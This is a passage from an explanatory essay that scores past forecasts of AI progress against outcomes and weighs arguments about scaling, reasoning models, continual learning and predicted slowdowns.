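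A fairer test uses obstacles that someone predicted scale could solve, and Gwern's 2022 essay contains several. Gwern treated music generation as something a company would get around to, and companies did. Gwern also expected the largest image models to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network. In later notes on the essay, Gwern calls this unproven and says that researchers abandoned the work, partly because they had turned to smaller models. Gwern also expected models to keep learning after release simply through continuous training. According to the same notes, research strongly supports this, but developers don't yet do it in practice.

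This record is weak evidence because developers work on what is profitable. A problem can stay open for years because nobody tried hard to solve it, and an outsider can't easily tell whether developers neglected it or tried and failed.

### Were reasoning models a new idea?

The argument is hardest to apply to the reasoning models of September 2024. They arrived when pre-training had become very expensive, and they let developers scale two new things, the amount of practice a model gets on problems with checkable answers and the amount of text it writes before it answers. More of the early gain came from the extra text than from the training, but models could not make good use of the extra text without the training.

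One test of whether this was science or engineering is whether the parts were new, and they were not. Turing had already tried to teach a simple machine with rewards and punishments, though by a method too unorthodox for him to call it a success. He also saw why such training could not come first. The information a learner gets from rewards and punishments cannot exceed their number, so most of its education has to come through some other channel. Reasoning models likewise learn from text before they learn from success and failure. Writing out intermediate steps was not new either. In 2022 Gwern listed such "inner-monologue" techniques among those that gave striking gains and could be improved further.

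A different criterion is whether anyone could have predicted the results by extrapolating the old method, and on this one reasoning training looks like a discovery. Models without it have gained 6 points a year on the ECI, against 14 for the best models. Over two years that makes a gap of 16 points. At about five points for each doubling of the 80% horizon, the gap corresponds to

2^(16/5) ≈ 9

or a ninefold difference in the length of task that a model completes dependably. The comparison flatters the new method, because developers moved their best people and most of their new ideas to reasoning models. With the same effort, the old method would have done better than 6 points a year.

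It also matters whether more compute could have replaced the idea. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists reasoning among the changes that can't really be expressed as efficiency gains, because it changed what models do. Epoch AI's illustration suggests it can be, at least partly. If the new training let a developer match an older model with a tenth of the pre-training compute, it was worth log 10 / log 5, or about 1.4 years of growth in compute. That would make it one of Amodei's rare tenfold savings, a large step but not a break with earlier progress. Byrnes also mentions claims that quite different training methods produce reasoning equally well. If those claims are right, the field didn't depend on finding this particular method.

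Reasoning models mostly combined known parts, but they matter for forecasting because the trend since 2024 would have been slower without this change of method, which no scaling law predicted. The original argument therefore needs a correction, because scale alone did not keep progress going. Companies with large research budgets also found a new way to use scale before the old one had stopped working. They have done this once, and whether they can do it again depends on how fundamental the next obstacle is.

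### The case for a missing idea

Carlini's *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* illustrates the worry with people who build taller and taller towers. They make steady progress upwards but will never reach the moon, because that takes a rocket. Earlier approaches to AI ended this way, including the expert systems that ran on hand-written rules. Carlini used to think that neural networks might too, but came to see a flaw in the analogy. Known physical laws explain why a tower can't reach the moon, but nobody has found a comparable law for neural networks. Critics therefore have to name something specific that training at scale does not produce.

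They disagree about when the field went wrong. According to Scott Alexander's 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, thinks AGI may come from deep learning but not from language models. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks it will combine insights from deep learning with something else. Sutskever, who once held that only data, compute and conviction were missing, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the age of scaling was giving way to a new age of research. Andrej Karpathy, another founding member of OpenAI, had told Patel a month earlier that useful agents would take about a decade, partly because models can't remember what people teach them on the job. Karpathy considered the problems hard but solvable, so he mainly disputes how soon they will be solved.

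Continual learning, which Karpathy said models lack, is the most specific candidate for a missing idea. A new employee is slow at first but much better after six months. Developers freeze a language model's parameters before release, so although it can read notes about earlier work, it doesn't build up skill as a person does.

Byrnes has argued that no amount of notes or longer memory will turn a system that learned by imitating text into a true continual learner. He also believes, but doesn't claim to have shown, that more training of the present kind can't do so either. When readers of Astral Codex Ten debated this after Alexander's essay, one objected that language models no longer learn only by imitation, and that their parameters keep changing throughout reinforcement learning. On this view the obstacle is commercial, because a developer that replaces its model every few months has little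 reason to let the old one go on learning, and every customer would need a separate copy that became obsolete with the next release.

Another reader pointed to the number of examples a learner needs. A person may pick up an office task from five or ten demonstrations. An agent that needed a hundred times as many would require 500 to 1,000, and few employers would put up with that. So even if developers unfroze the parameters, the agent might learn too slowly to be useful. The main disagreement is over whether more scale would speed up its learning, and no public experiment has tested this on a leading model.

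### Would a new paradigm slow progress down?

Alexander argues that even if the critics are right, it doesn't follow that AGI is far away. He uses "Lindy's Law", a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted t years so far will probably last about as long again. In its usual form, the chance that a successor arrives within the next x years is

x / (x + t)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, and Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010. The formula gives these waiting times from 2026:

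| A new idea as big as | Age | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning | 16 years | about 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

Alexander concludes from the 25% column that anyone who insists AGI needs another breakthrough should still give it a one-in-four chance of arriving in three to five years, about as soon as optimists expect AGI without one. He thinks even this estimate is too slow, because the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace and AI systems will increasingly help them.

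The last column matters as much as the first. By the same rule, there is a one-in-four chance that the next idea as big as the transformer takes more than 27 years. The rule shows how uncertain the date is, which is equally a reason to doubt confident predictions of delay and of no delay.

Alexander also makes a stronger claim, that a new paradigm would cause hardly any delay. He argues that companies would switch to one as soon as language models stopped improving with scale. They already have proposals, and a few months of trial and error would show which one works. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but most of that time went into scaling up, and the data centres now exist. Progress would then resume where language models had left off, at about the same rate.

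Reasoning models are the best example in favour of the argument, since developers introduced them without any visible pause. The best counterexample is the 43-year gap in Alexander's own list of landmark discoveries, between the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network, in 1967 and deep learning in 2010. Defenders can cite Sutskever's explanation that the ideas existed in those decades and only compute and data were missing. That may be right, in which case today's abundant compute should shorten the next gap. But this is reassuring only if the next idea already exists, because no amount of compute guarantees when someone will think of a new one.

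Progress under a new paradigm might not resume at the old rate, either. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes expects a paradigm that wouldn't depend on training data for its abilities and would need very little compute. That would make experiments cheap and progress sudden. Growth in training compute would then be a poor guide to timing, because the new paradigm could take a long time to arrive and then advance very fast.

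### The evidence since 2024

The argument's defenders can point to the ECI, which kept rising through a change of training method, without a pause while the field waited for a new idea. They can also point to tests that were meant to require something beyond current methods, but that models later saturated. Critics reasonably reply to the second point that developers can train models on any task that software can score, and that METR found models much weaker at work that required judgment.

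The evidence on continual learning favours the critics so far, since the models people use still have frozen parameters four years after Gwern expected scale to solve the problem. But companies have had little reason to sell models that keep learning, so the lack of them is weak evidence that they are impossible.

Slow progress on reliability is harder to explain away, because customers want reliable agents and developers have every reason to supply them. OpenAI's agents became much better at long tasks between March and October 2026, but their 80% horizon seems to have stayed near a quarter of an hour. We would expect this if Narayanan is right that compute alone doesn't make agents dependable. Seven months at one company is a short record, but if that horizon hasn't grown after another few years of growth in compute, it will be hard to keep calling reliability an engineering problem.

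## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Nobody can settle in advance whether AI research lacks an essential idea. But many people have forecast AI progress with specific numbers and dates, and enough of those dates have now passed to compare the forecasts with what happened.

Most of the scored forecasts come from four exercises. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its participants included subject-matter experts and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. AI Digest, a website about AI trends, surveyed 421 people in the winter of 2024–25 about the year ahead. Since June 2025 the Forecasting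 Research Institute has regularly surveyed a standing panel of experts.

The table gives median forecasts, except for the 2022 tournament, where it gives the probability that forecasters assigned to the result models later achieved.

| Made in | Forecasters | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Hypermind | MATH (competition problems), June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| 2021 | Hypermind | MMLU (exam questions), June 2022 | 57.1% | about 68% |
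| 2022 | Hypermind | MMLU, June 2023 | 72.5% | 86% |
| 2022 | Superforecasters / experts | MATH | 9.3% / 21.4% chance | happened |
| 2022 | Superforecasters / experts | MMLU | 7.2% / 25% chance | happened |
| 2022 | Superforecasters / experts | QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% / 43.5% chance | happened |
| 2022 | Superforecasters / experts | Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% / 8.6% chance | happened |
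| Winter 2024–25 | AI Digest survey | RE-Bench (AI research tasks), end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Winter 2024–25 | AI Digest survey | FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Winter 2024–25 | AI Digest survey | SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Winter 2024–25 | AI Digest survey | OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Winter 2024–25 | AI Digest survey | Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
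| Winter 2024–25 | AI Digest survey | Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Winter 2024–25 | AI Digest survey | Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |
| Late 2025 | Expert panel | LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems, 2026 | 14% | at least 33% |
| Spring 2026 | Expert panel | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |

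### A record that fell on the last day

On the MATH benchmark, a model has to work out each answer instead of picking it from a list. The record was 6.9% when Hypermind's forecasters made their predictions, and they expected it to nearly double by 30 June 2022. On that day, Google published a score of 50.3% for its model Minerva, about seven times the earlier record. If the deadline had been a day earlier, the record would still have been about 7%, and the same forecast would have counted as slightly too high.

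The size of the miss is therefore partly due to chance timing. But the forecasters had assigned probabilities to the full range of possible scores, and they considered a jump to 50.3% almost impossible. Similar jumps had happened before. On LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty a forecaster could express, which may have made the ranges too narrow. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, which used software without that limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that models would score above 50.3% in 2026. In 2021, Steinhardt was surprised that the Hypermind crowd expected more than 50% by 2025.

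The forecasters did better on the contest's two other benchmarks. Models improved somewhat faster than expected at recognising actions in videos, and somewhat more slowly at classifying images altered to cause errors. Both results fell within the range that the forecasters had considered plausible.

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. The best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, meaning he had given a 41% chance of a lower score. The best MMLU score was 86%, at the 66th percentile. Results near the middle suggest good forecasting, though two results are very little evidence. The combined forecast on Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict events, did about as well as Steinhardt's. Hypermind's crowd came close on MATH but for the second year running had almost ruled out the MMLU result.

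Steinhardt also published his reasons, so he could check whether he had been right by luck. Most of the improvements he had listed did happen, but he had forgotten that bigger models would also train on more text. The outcome also depended on MATH's ban on calculators. Soon after the deadline, researchers reported 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could run its own code.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, concludes from these two rounds that machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters still underestimated progress. The evidence that the researchers improved is thin. Their poor showing in the first year was mostly Steinhardt's impression from conversations, and the researchers who gave numerical forecasts in the second year were volunteers.

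### Olympiad gold at odds of 2.3%

The 2022 tournament gives a better comparison between experts and superforecasters, because both groups answered the same questions. Between June and October, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people forecast and argue with each other. Of its 172 questions, 38 had known answers by mid-2025.

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters were further off. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes of the four AI questions in the table an average probability of 9.7%, while experts gave them 24.6%. The olympiad result in July 2025 surprised both groups most, and even the experts had given it less than a one in eleven chance.

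Minerva again explains part of the gap. In their first round of forecasts, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that a model would score above 55% on MATH in 2024. Many of them seem to have missed that Minerva had just reached 50%. They raised their forecasts a great deal in the final round, but these were still too low.

These four misses should not count as separate failures, because the questions all depended on how fast language models would improve. Anyone who underestimated that would get all four wrong.

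General caution about new technology does not explain the low forecasts for AI, because the same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but the price was $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year. The median superforecast was 32 times as high, and the median expert forecast was 60 times as high.

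Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. Yet the typical participant did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical participant's, but it still did not beat the extended trend. The institute points out that the questions favoured the formulas, since many concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Even so, the results give some reason to doubt that expert judgment adds much to extending the current trend over two or three years.

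### The 2025 survey

The people who answered AI Digest's survey were unusual. The website recruited them mainly through its newsletter and X account. Most of those with experience in AI had five years or less of it, and half of all respondents expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, according to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025). During that time, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, which scored much higher than earlier models.

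Epoch AI found that the median forecasts for the five benchmarks were mostly good. Two were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. About a third of respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Depending on the benchmark, 70% to 87% of these ranges contained it, with an average of 81%. Forecasters did much worse in 2021, when the results for both language benchmarks fell almost outside what they had thought possible.

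The combined median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath was accurate only because two errors offset each other. The median was about 30 points too low among respondents who answered before the o3 announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. At the end of 2024, OpenAI reported a score of 24% for o3, which was already above the early group's forecast for the end of 2025.

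The largest benchmark error was on Cybench, where models beat the forecast by 20 points. Some respondents had reasoned that the tasks were hard without looking at how fast scores had been rising, and others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores. On SWE-bench Verified, the forecast was too high. Respondents expected the best single model to score 88%, slightly more than the 87% of problems that at least one of the models Epoch AI had tested could solve.

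The forecasts for RE-Bench and OSWorld are harder to score than the table suggests. The RE-Bench result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and stronger models might have done better. OSWorld's organisers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so forecasters had predicted scores on a partly different test.

Respondents did worst on revenue. They expected the three companies to take in money at a rate of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the actual rate was nearly twice that. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. By December the true total was about $6.4 billion. The error can therefore be split in two:

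stale starting figure: 6.4 / 4.7 ≈ 1.36

growth faster than expected: (30.4 / 6.4) / (16 / 4.7) ≈ 1.40

Together these account for the 1.9-fold miss, in about equal parts. Respondents still underestimated growth. Their forecasts implied growth by a factor of 3.4, but the companies grew by a factor of 4.8. Only 58% of the 80% ranges for revenue contained the actual result.

Forecasts of public concern about AI were too high. The share of Americans who named computers or technology as the country's most important problem rose from about 0.4% to 0.6%, but the median forecast was 2%. A few forecasters expected more than 5% because they thought job losses and safety fears would get people's attention.

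The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. Respondents gave a 60% chance of an increase for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened, so the last forecast looks too low. That judgment is less certain than a test score, because OpenAI rewrote its rating system in April 2025, and AI Digest had expected at the time that nobody would be able to resolve the weapons question.

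Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores no more accurately than those who expected such machines later. The second group was slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance. People can agree closely about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when human-level machines will arrive.

### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

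The Forecasting Research Institute's panel includes computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and superforecasters. Most of its questions are about dates further in the future, but the few early results suggest that its members still underestimate AI progress on benchmarks.

In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* treats this as evidence that experts substantially underestimated progress. However, the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five, about three more than the 2026 forecast implied. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the best earlier models had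 solved only one problem each but three different problems between them, and that GPT-5.2 added just two to that total.

The panel's forecast for METR's time horizon is more informative because METR has a longer record. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the 80% horizon stood at 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, 8.4 months later. That implies a doubling time of

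8.4 / log₂(3.4 / 1.5) ≈ 7.1 months

This rate is about METR's average since 2019, and much slower than the doubling every four months or so of recent years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos. The forecast may still be close, but only if almost no progress followed in the remaining months. Ajeya Cotra's forecast of the 50% horizon for 2026 also looked too low by early March, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

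The panel also forecast when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The experts' median was 2030, the superforecasters' 2028 and the general public's 2037. If the horizon kept doubling about every four months, it would reach eight hours about half a year after Mythos. The experts' median therefore implied a sharp slowdown. Some caution is reasonable, since the 80% horizon has at times stayed flat while the 50% horizon grew.

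Members of the panel disagreed a great deal, which the median forecasts don't show. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A quarter of the superforecasters predicted at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030, nearly twice the median expert's figure. Some members of the panel may well have been forecasting accurately, and the institute hopes to identify them as more questions resolve.

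### Predictions that came true late or not at all

Forecasters have made the opposite error, expecting progress too soon, for much longer. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had built one of the first AI programs, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970 a magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, though he later disputed the quotation.

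Simon and Minsky based their forecasts on a few early programs that did impressive things in small, well-defined domains. They had no series of measurements to extend, and assumed that progress in other domains would come at a similar pace. The failure of their forecasts is good evidence against that kind of reasoning, but weaker evidence against extending a measured trend by a year or two.

In 2016, when image recognition was improving fast, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Both periods have passed, and hospitals still employ radiologists, who use AI to help them read scans. American training programmes offered a record number of places in 2025. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and had only image analysis in mind. Radiologists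 also examine patients, advise other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis, so even an accurate forecast about scans would have been little help in predicting jobs.

A larger set of overestimates comes from a Metaculus tournament that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 of its 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. For each one, he worked out where the result fell within the crowd's forecast distribution. Across all the questions, results fell above and below the crowd's median equally often, as expected if the crowd had no bias.

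The balance disappeared when Prieto separated the questions by type. The crowd had expected too little progress on benchmarks, and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Its forecasts of economic measures, such as the value of technology companies, were slightly too high, but that could have been chance. When forecasts were too high, they were often far too high, with the result more likely to fall in the bottom tenth of the crowd's distribution than between there and the median.

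The overestimates of compute are consistent with the growth in training compute since 2010, because the tournament asked instead about chip performance per dollar and the total power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Prieto doubts that the supercomputer list has much to do with AI. He also warns that the number of papers in any half-year depends on conference deadlines, and that nearly all the questions closed before or soon after the release of ChatGPT. A 2021 analysis of 64 earlier Metaculus questions about AI found weak signs that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred.

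People may overestimate the likelihood of technological events more generally. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a study of about a million resolved forecasts from Metaculus and three prediction markets. The forecasts were well calibrated overall, so events given a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time. But technology was one of the areas in which the platforms' probabilities were too high, according to *Study from Tel Aviv University* (Blizovsky, 2026), a Hebrew account of the work. That category is much wider than AI, and most of its questions are about whether something will happen by a deadline, which is different from predicting a score.

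### How "AI 2027" compares with events

"AI 2027" is the best-known forecast of very fast progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published it in April 2025 as a month-by-month story in which AI companies automate programming in early 2027 and then most of their own research. The report presents this as one plausible course of events, and some of its authors thought later dates more likely.

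The scenario predicted a top score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the record was only 80.9% at the end of the year. It also predicted 65% on OSWorld by mid-2025. Models passed that level later than forecast and reached 72.6% by the end of the year. When the authors graded their predictions for 2025, they found that measurable progress had gone at about two thirds of the predicted pace, while most of the scenario's descriptions of AI systems were on schedule.

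The scenario places automated programming in March 2027, 23 months after publication. If progress stayed at two thirds of the scenario's pace, automated programming would take about 35 months and arrive in early 2028. A one-year delay is small for a long-range forecast. The estimate is uncertain, though, because the scenario predicts that progress will accelerate, and one year of results from before the acceleration can't test that prediction.

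Researchers at the AI Futures Project have revised their dates for AGI in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* (2026) shows that three of them moved their estimates later during 2025, and that Kokotajlo and Lifland then moved theirs earlier in 2026. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the group's August revision, shortened the timelines slightly more. Changing an estimate in response to evidence is good forecasting, but these reversals show how much a date for AGI can depend on the past few months of news.

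Thomas Larsen and Kokotajlo wrote a scenario that was too fast, but they forecast well in the AI Digest survey, which they answered before publishing the scenario. Larsen came 16th and Kokotajlo 41st out of 413, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Both did worst on RE-Bench, where they expected more progress than there was. They did well on Cybench, where the median respondent's forecast was too low, and on public concern, where it was too high.

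Metaculus forecasts show a similar reversal. Between 2021 and 2024, the median date for the first general AI system moved decades earlier, to around 2031, and during 2025 it moved a year or two later. Nobody can score this forecast yet, but if the forecasters were right to move it later, their 2024 date was too early. In that case, the same people who had underestimated how fast test scores would rise then overreacted to the rise.

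### Where the errors fall

Most of the underestimates were of benchmark scores. Hypermind's crowd, both groups in the 2022 tournament, the Metaculus crowd and the expert panel all expected less progress on benchmarks than there was. The overestimates were mostly about developments beyond benchmarks, such as doctors losing their jobs, the public becoming alarmed, or a machine being able to do everything a person can.

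Revenue is an exception to this pattern. It is a real-world consequence of AI, yet even a group unusually confident in AI predicted only about half of it. This may be because a company can sell a tool as soon as customers find it useful, while replacing a radiologist requires reorganising a hospital. OpenAI's higher rating for weapons risk is another exception, although it reflects the company's judgment of what a model could do, not harm that occurred.

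Short-range forecasts have improved, at least among people who follow the field closely. In 2021 the Hypermind crowd's forecasts for MATH and MMLU, made less than a year ahead, missed by an average of about 24 points. In 2025 the AI Digest respondents missed by an average of about 10 points on the four benchmarks scored in percentages. The tests were different, and the 2025 forecasters had many more past results to look at. The expert panel's low forecasts from the same period suggest that not everyone's forecasts have improved.

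The record of AI forecasts is a small and selected sample. Researchers write benchmarks that current models fail, so scores on a new one can rise a lot but fall only a little. Forecasters are also more likely to be asked about tests that companies are trying to beat. The famous overestimates are selected too, because people remember Simon and Hinton for being wrong and forget their contemporaries who were cautious or roughly right. Nearly every scored forecast comes from the same five years and concerns the same family of models, so the record is closer to a single observation than to dozens of separate ones.

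Accuracy on short-range questions also doesn't show whose long-range forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions from the 2022 tournament and their views on this century's risks. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written about advanced AI for decades, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, close to the odds each group had given for olympiad gold.

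## Predictions that progress was about to stop

Most of the forecasts scored so far included a number and a date. The best-known claims that AI was about to stall are vaguer, and people often quote them as if they all predicted the same thing. Some were about the cost of training, others about one way of building models, and only a few about what AI systems in general would be able to do.

### Two calculations of what anyone could afford

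Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, asked how long anyone could pay for the growth in training compute that OpenAI had just reported. The compute in the largest experiments was growing tenfold about once a year, while the price of compute fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest experiment was therefore growing tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million. For a ceiling, he took 1% of US GDP, or $200 billion, roughly the share that the Manhattan Project took at its peak. The time left was then

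log₁₀($200 billion / $10 million) × (1.1 to 1.4 years) ≈ 5 to 6 years

A technology company willing to spend $20 billion would reach its limit in about four years. Specialised chips that made compute a thousand times cheaper would add another three or four years. Carey concluded that the trend could last 3.5 to 10 years at most and might end sooner.

The trend ended almost at once. If it had lasted even to the early end of Carey's range, the largest training run would have reached about 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP by spring 2022. Grok 4's training run, the largest with a public estimate, used less than half of that in 2025. Carey was right to be sceptical, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI was wrong when he told a congressional committee in 2018 that he expected the trend to continue for five more years.

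In January 2022 Lohn and Musser, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), repeated the exercise using Google's rental prices for its AI chips. They extended OpenAI's trend line and compared the cost of the largest training run with the costs of some famously expensive projects.

| Cost of one training run | About as much as | Date on the trend line |
|---|---|---|
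| $3.5 billion | The National Ignition Facility, a fusion laboratory | October 2022 |
| $13.25 billion | The search for the Higgs boson | May 2023 |
| $450 billion | A year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's economy | October 2024 |
| More than $20 trillion | US GDP | June 2026 |

Errors in the inputs would hardly change these dates. Carey's figure for NASA's peak share of GDP is about a quarter of Lohn and Musser's, but using it would bring the Apollo date forward by only seven months. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, the last date would slip to May 2027. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest and perhaps already had.

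They also argued that by the end of 2025, a single model on the trend line would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years, and that ten times as many chips would postpone this by only a year. Traffic between chips was another problem. The largest models no longer fitted on one chip, so developers had to split them up and pass results back and forth, and some experts doubted that developers could spread a model like GPT-3 over many more chips than they already had.

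Lohn and Musser were right that training compute would fall behind the trend line, which would have produced a run the size of Grok 4's in about September 2022, almost three years before the real one. But they also expected progress to depend less on scale and more on better algorithms and specialised applications, and they advised governments to prioritise researchers' skills over buying compute. Training compute kept growing by a factor of four or five a year. They had estimated that a GPT-4 with a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-3 would need at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days, or 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The real GPT-4 came out 14 months after their estimate and used perhaps half as much. Engineers also managed to handle the traffic between larger numbers of chips. The largest language model that Lohn and Musser described had trained on 4,480 chips, and by 2024 Meta was using more than three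 times as many.

Neither calculation predicted that AI would stop improving. Lohn and Musser wrote that progress "will not grind to a halt". The break they predicted turned out to be a change from one exponential trend to a slower one.

Some people did draw pessimistic conclusions about capability from OpenAI's compute data, and AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* sets out this reading. If compute had been growing faster than people realised, then each unit of it had produced less progress than they thought, and the growth was also harder to sustain. Compute growth did slow, as this reading suggested, but capability accelerated years later, in 2024, so slower compute growth was a poor guide to capability.

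Estimating a spending ceiling also means guessing how much investors will tolerate. In March 2024, the think tank CNAS projected that private companies could pay for a model trained with about a million times GPT-4's effective compute, without government money or a breakthrough in chip manufacturing. Carey and CNAS both reasoned from costs, but they disagreed widely about how much room was left for growth.

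### "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall"

Two months after Lohn and Musser's report, Nautilus published Gary Marcus's *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), the essay people most often quote as a failed prediction. Marcus wrote that deep learning was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". He argued that scaling laws describe how well a model predicts words, which is not the same as understanding them, and that these laws are observations that might not hold forever, like Moore's law. He also cited recent tests of models larger than GPT-3, which had shown that scaling was starting to falter on truthfulness, toxicity, reasoning and common sense.

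Marcus took his examples from the systems of the day. Given a story about a thirsty person who pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, GPT-3 wrote that the person drank it and died. In a 2021 contest to play NetHack, a computer game with a new dungeon every time, a program built on hand-written rules beat the best deep-learning entry by three to one. Marcus wanted hybrids that combined neural networks with symbol manipulation, meaning explicit operations on symbols like those used in algebra and ordinary software.

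Marcus gave no date. He had already written in *Deep Learning*, a 2018 paper, that the method "may well be approaching a wall", and he traced that expectation back to 2012. Nobody can prove an undated warning wrong on any particular day, but for the same reason Marcus could claim little credit for foresight if deep learning stalled in the 2030s.

The measures he listed as faltering are easier to check. Reasoning improved quickly, at least in mathematics, where Minerva's jump on the MATH benchmark came three months after the essay. Truthfulness has been a more lasting problem, and in August 2025 a reviewer could still easily get GPT-5 to make up facts.

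AI systems have also partly adopted the symbol manipulation that Marcus recommended. GPT-4 did better on MATH when it could run its own code, and running code is symbol manipulation in his sense. But the neural network wrote that code, and it learned to do so mostly through the scaling that Marcus doubted.

Marcus later told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that the essay had been about why scaling would not lead to AGI. That claim is narrower than the title suggests, and it has not been settled. If the essay is read as a forecast that language models would soon stop getting much better, it was proved wrong within a year.

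### The slowdown reports of November 2024

The next warnings came from inside the companies. In November 2024, The Information's *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows* described disappointment with Orion, OpenAI's next large model. The Decoder's summary of that story, *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*, said Orion was better at language but not reliably better at programming.

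Bloomberg reported similar trouble at three companies in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI*, republished by NDTV. Google's next Gemini model was falling short of internal expectations. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus beat its predecessor, but by less than expected given its size and cost. Part of the weakness of OpenAI's Orion came from a lack of new programming data. Dario Amodei said on a podcast that scaling laws were not laws of the universe, and that he would bet on them continuing but was not certain they would.

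In *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*, a Reuters article, Hu and Tong (2024) reported that Ilya Sutskever, one of the leading advocates of scaling, had told them that the gains from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. But the article also described how AI companies were turning to models that work longer on each answer. It quoted Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, as saying that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds about a hand had improved its play as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer.

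Sparks (2024) went further in *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown*, concluding from the same news that the era of "explosive, exponential AI growth may be coming to an end".

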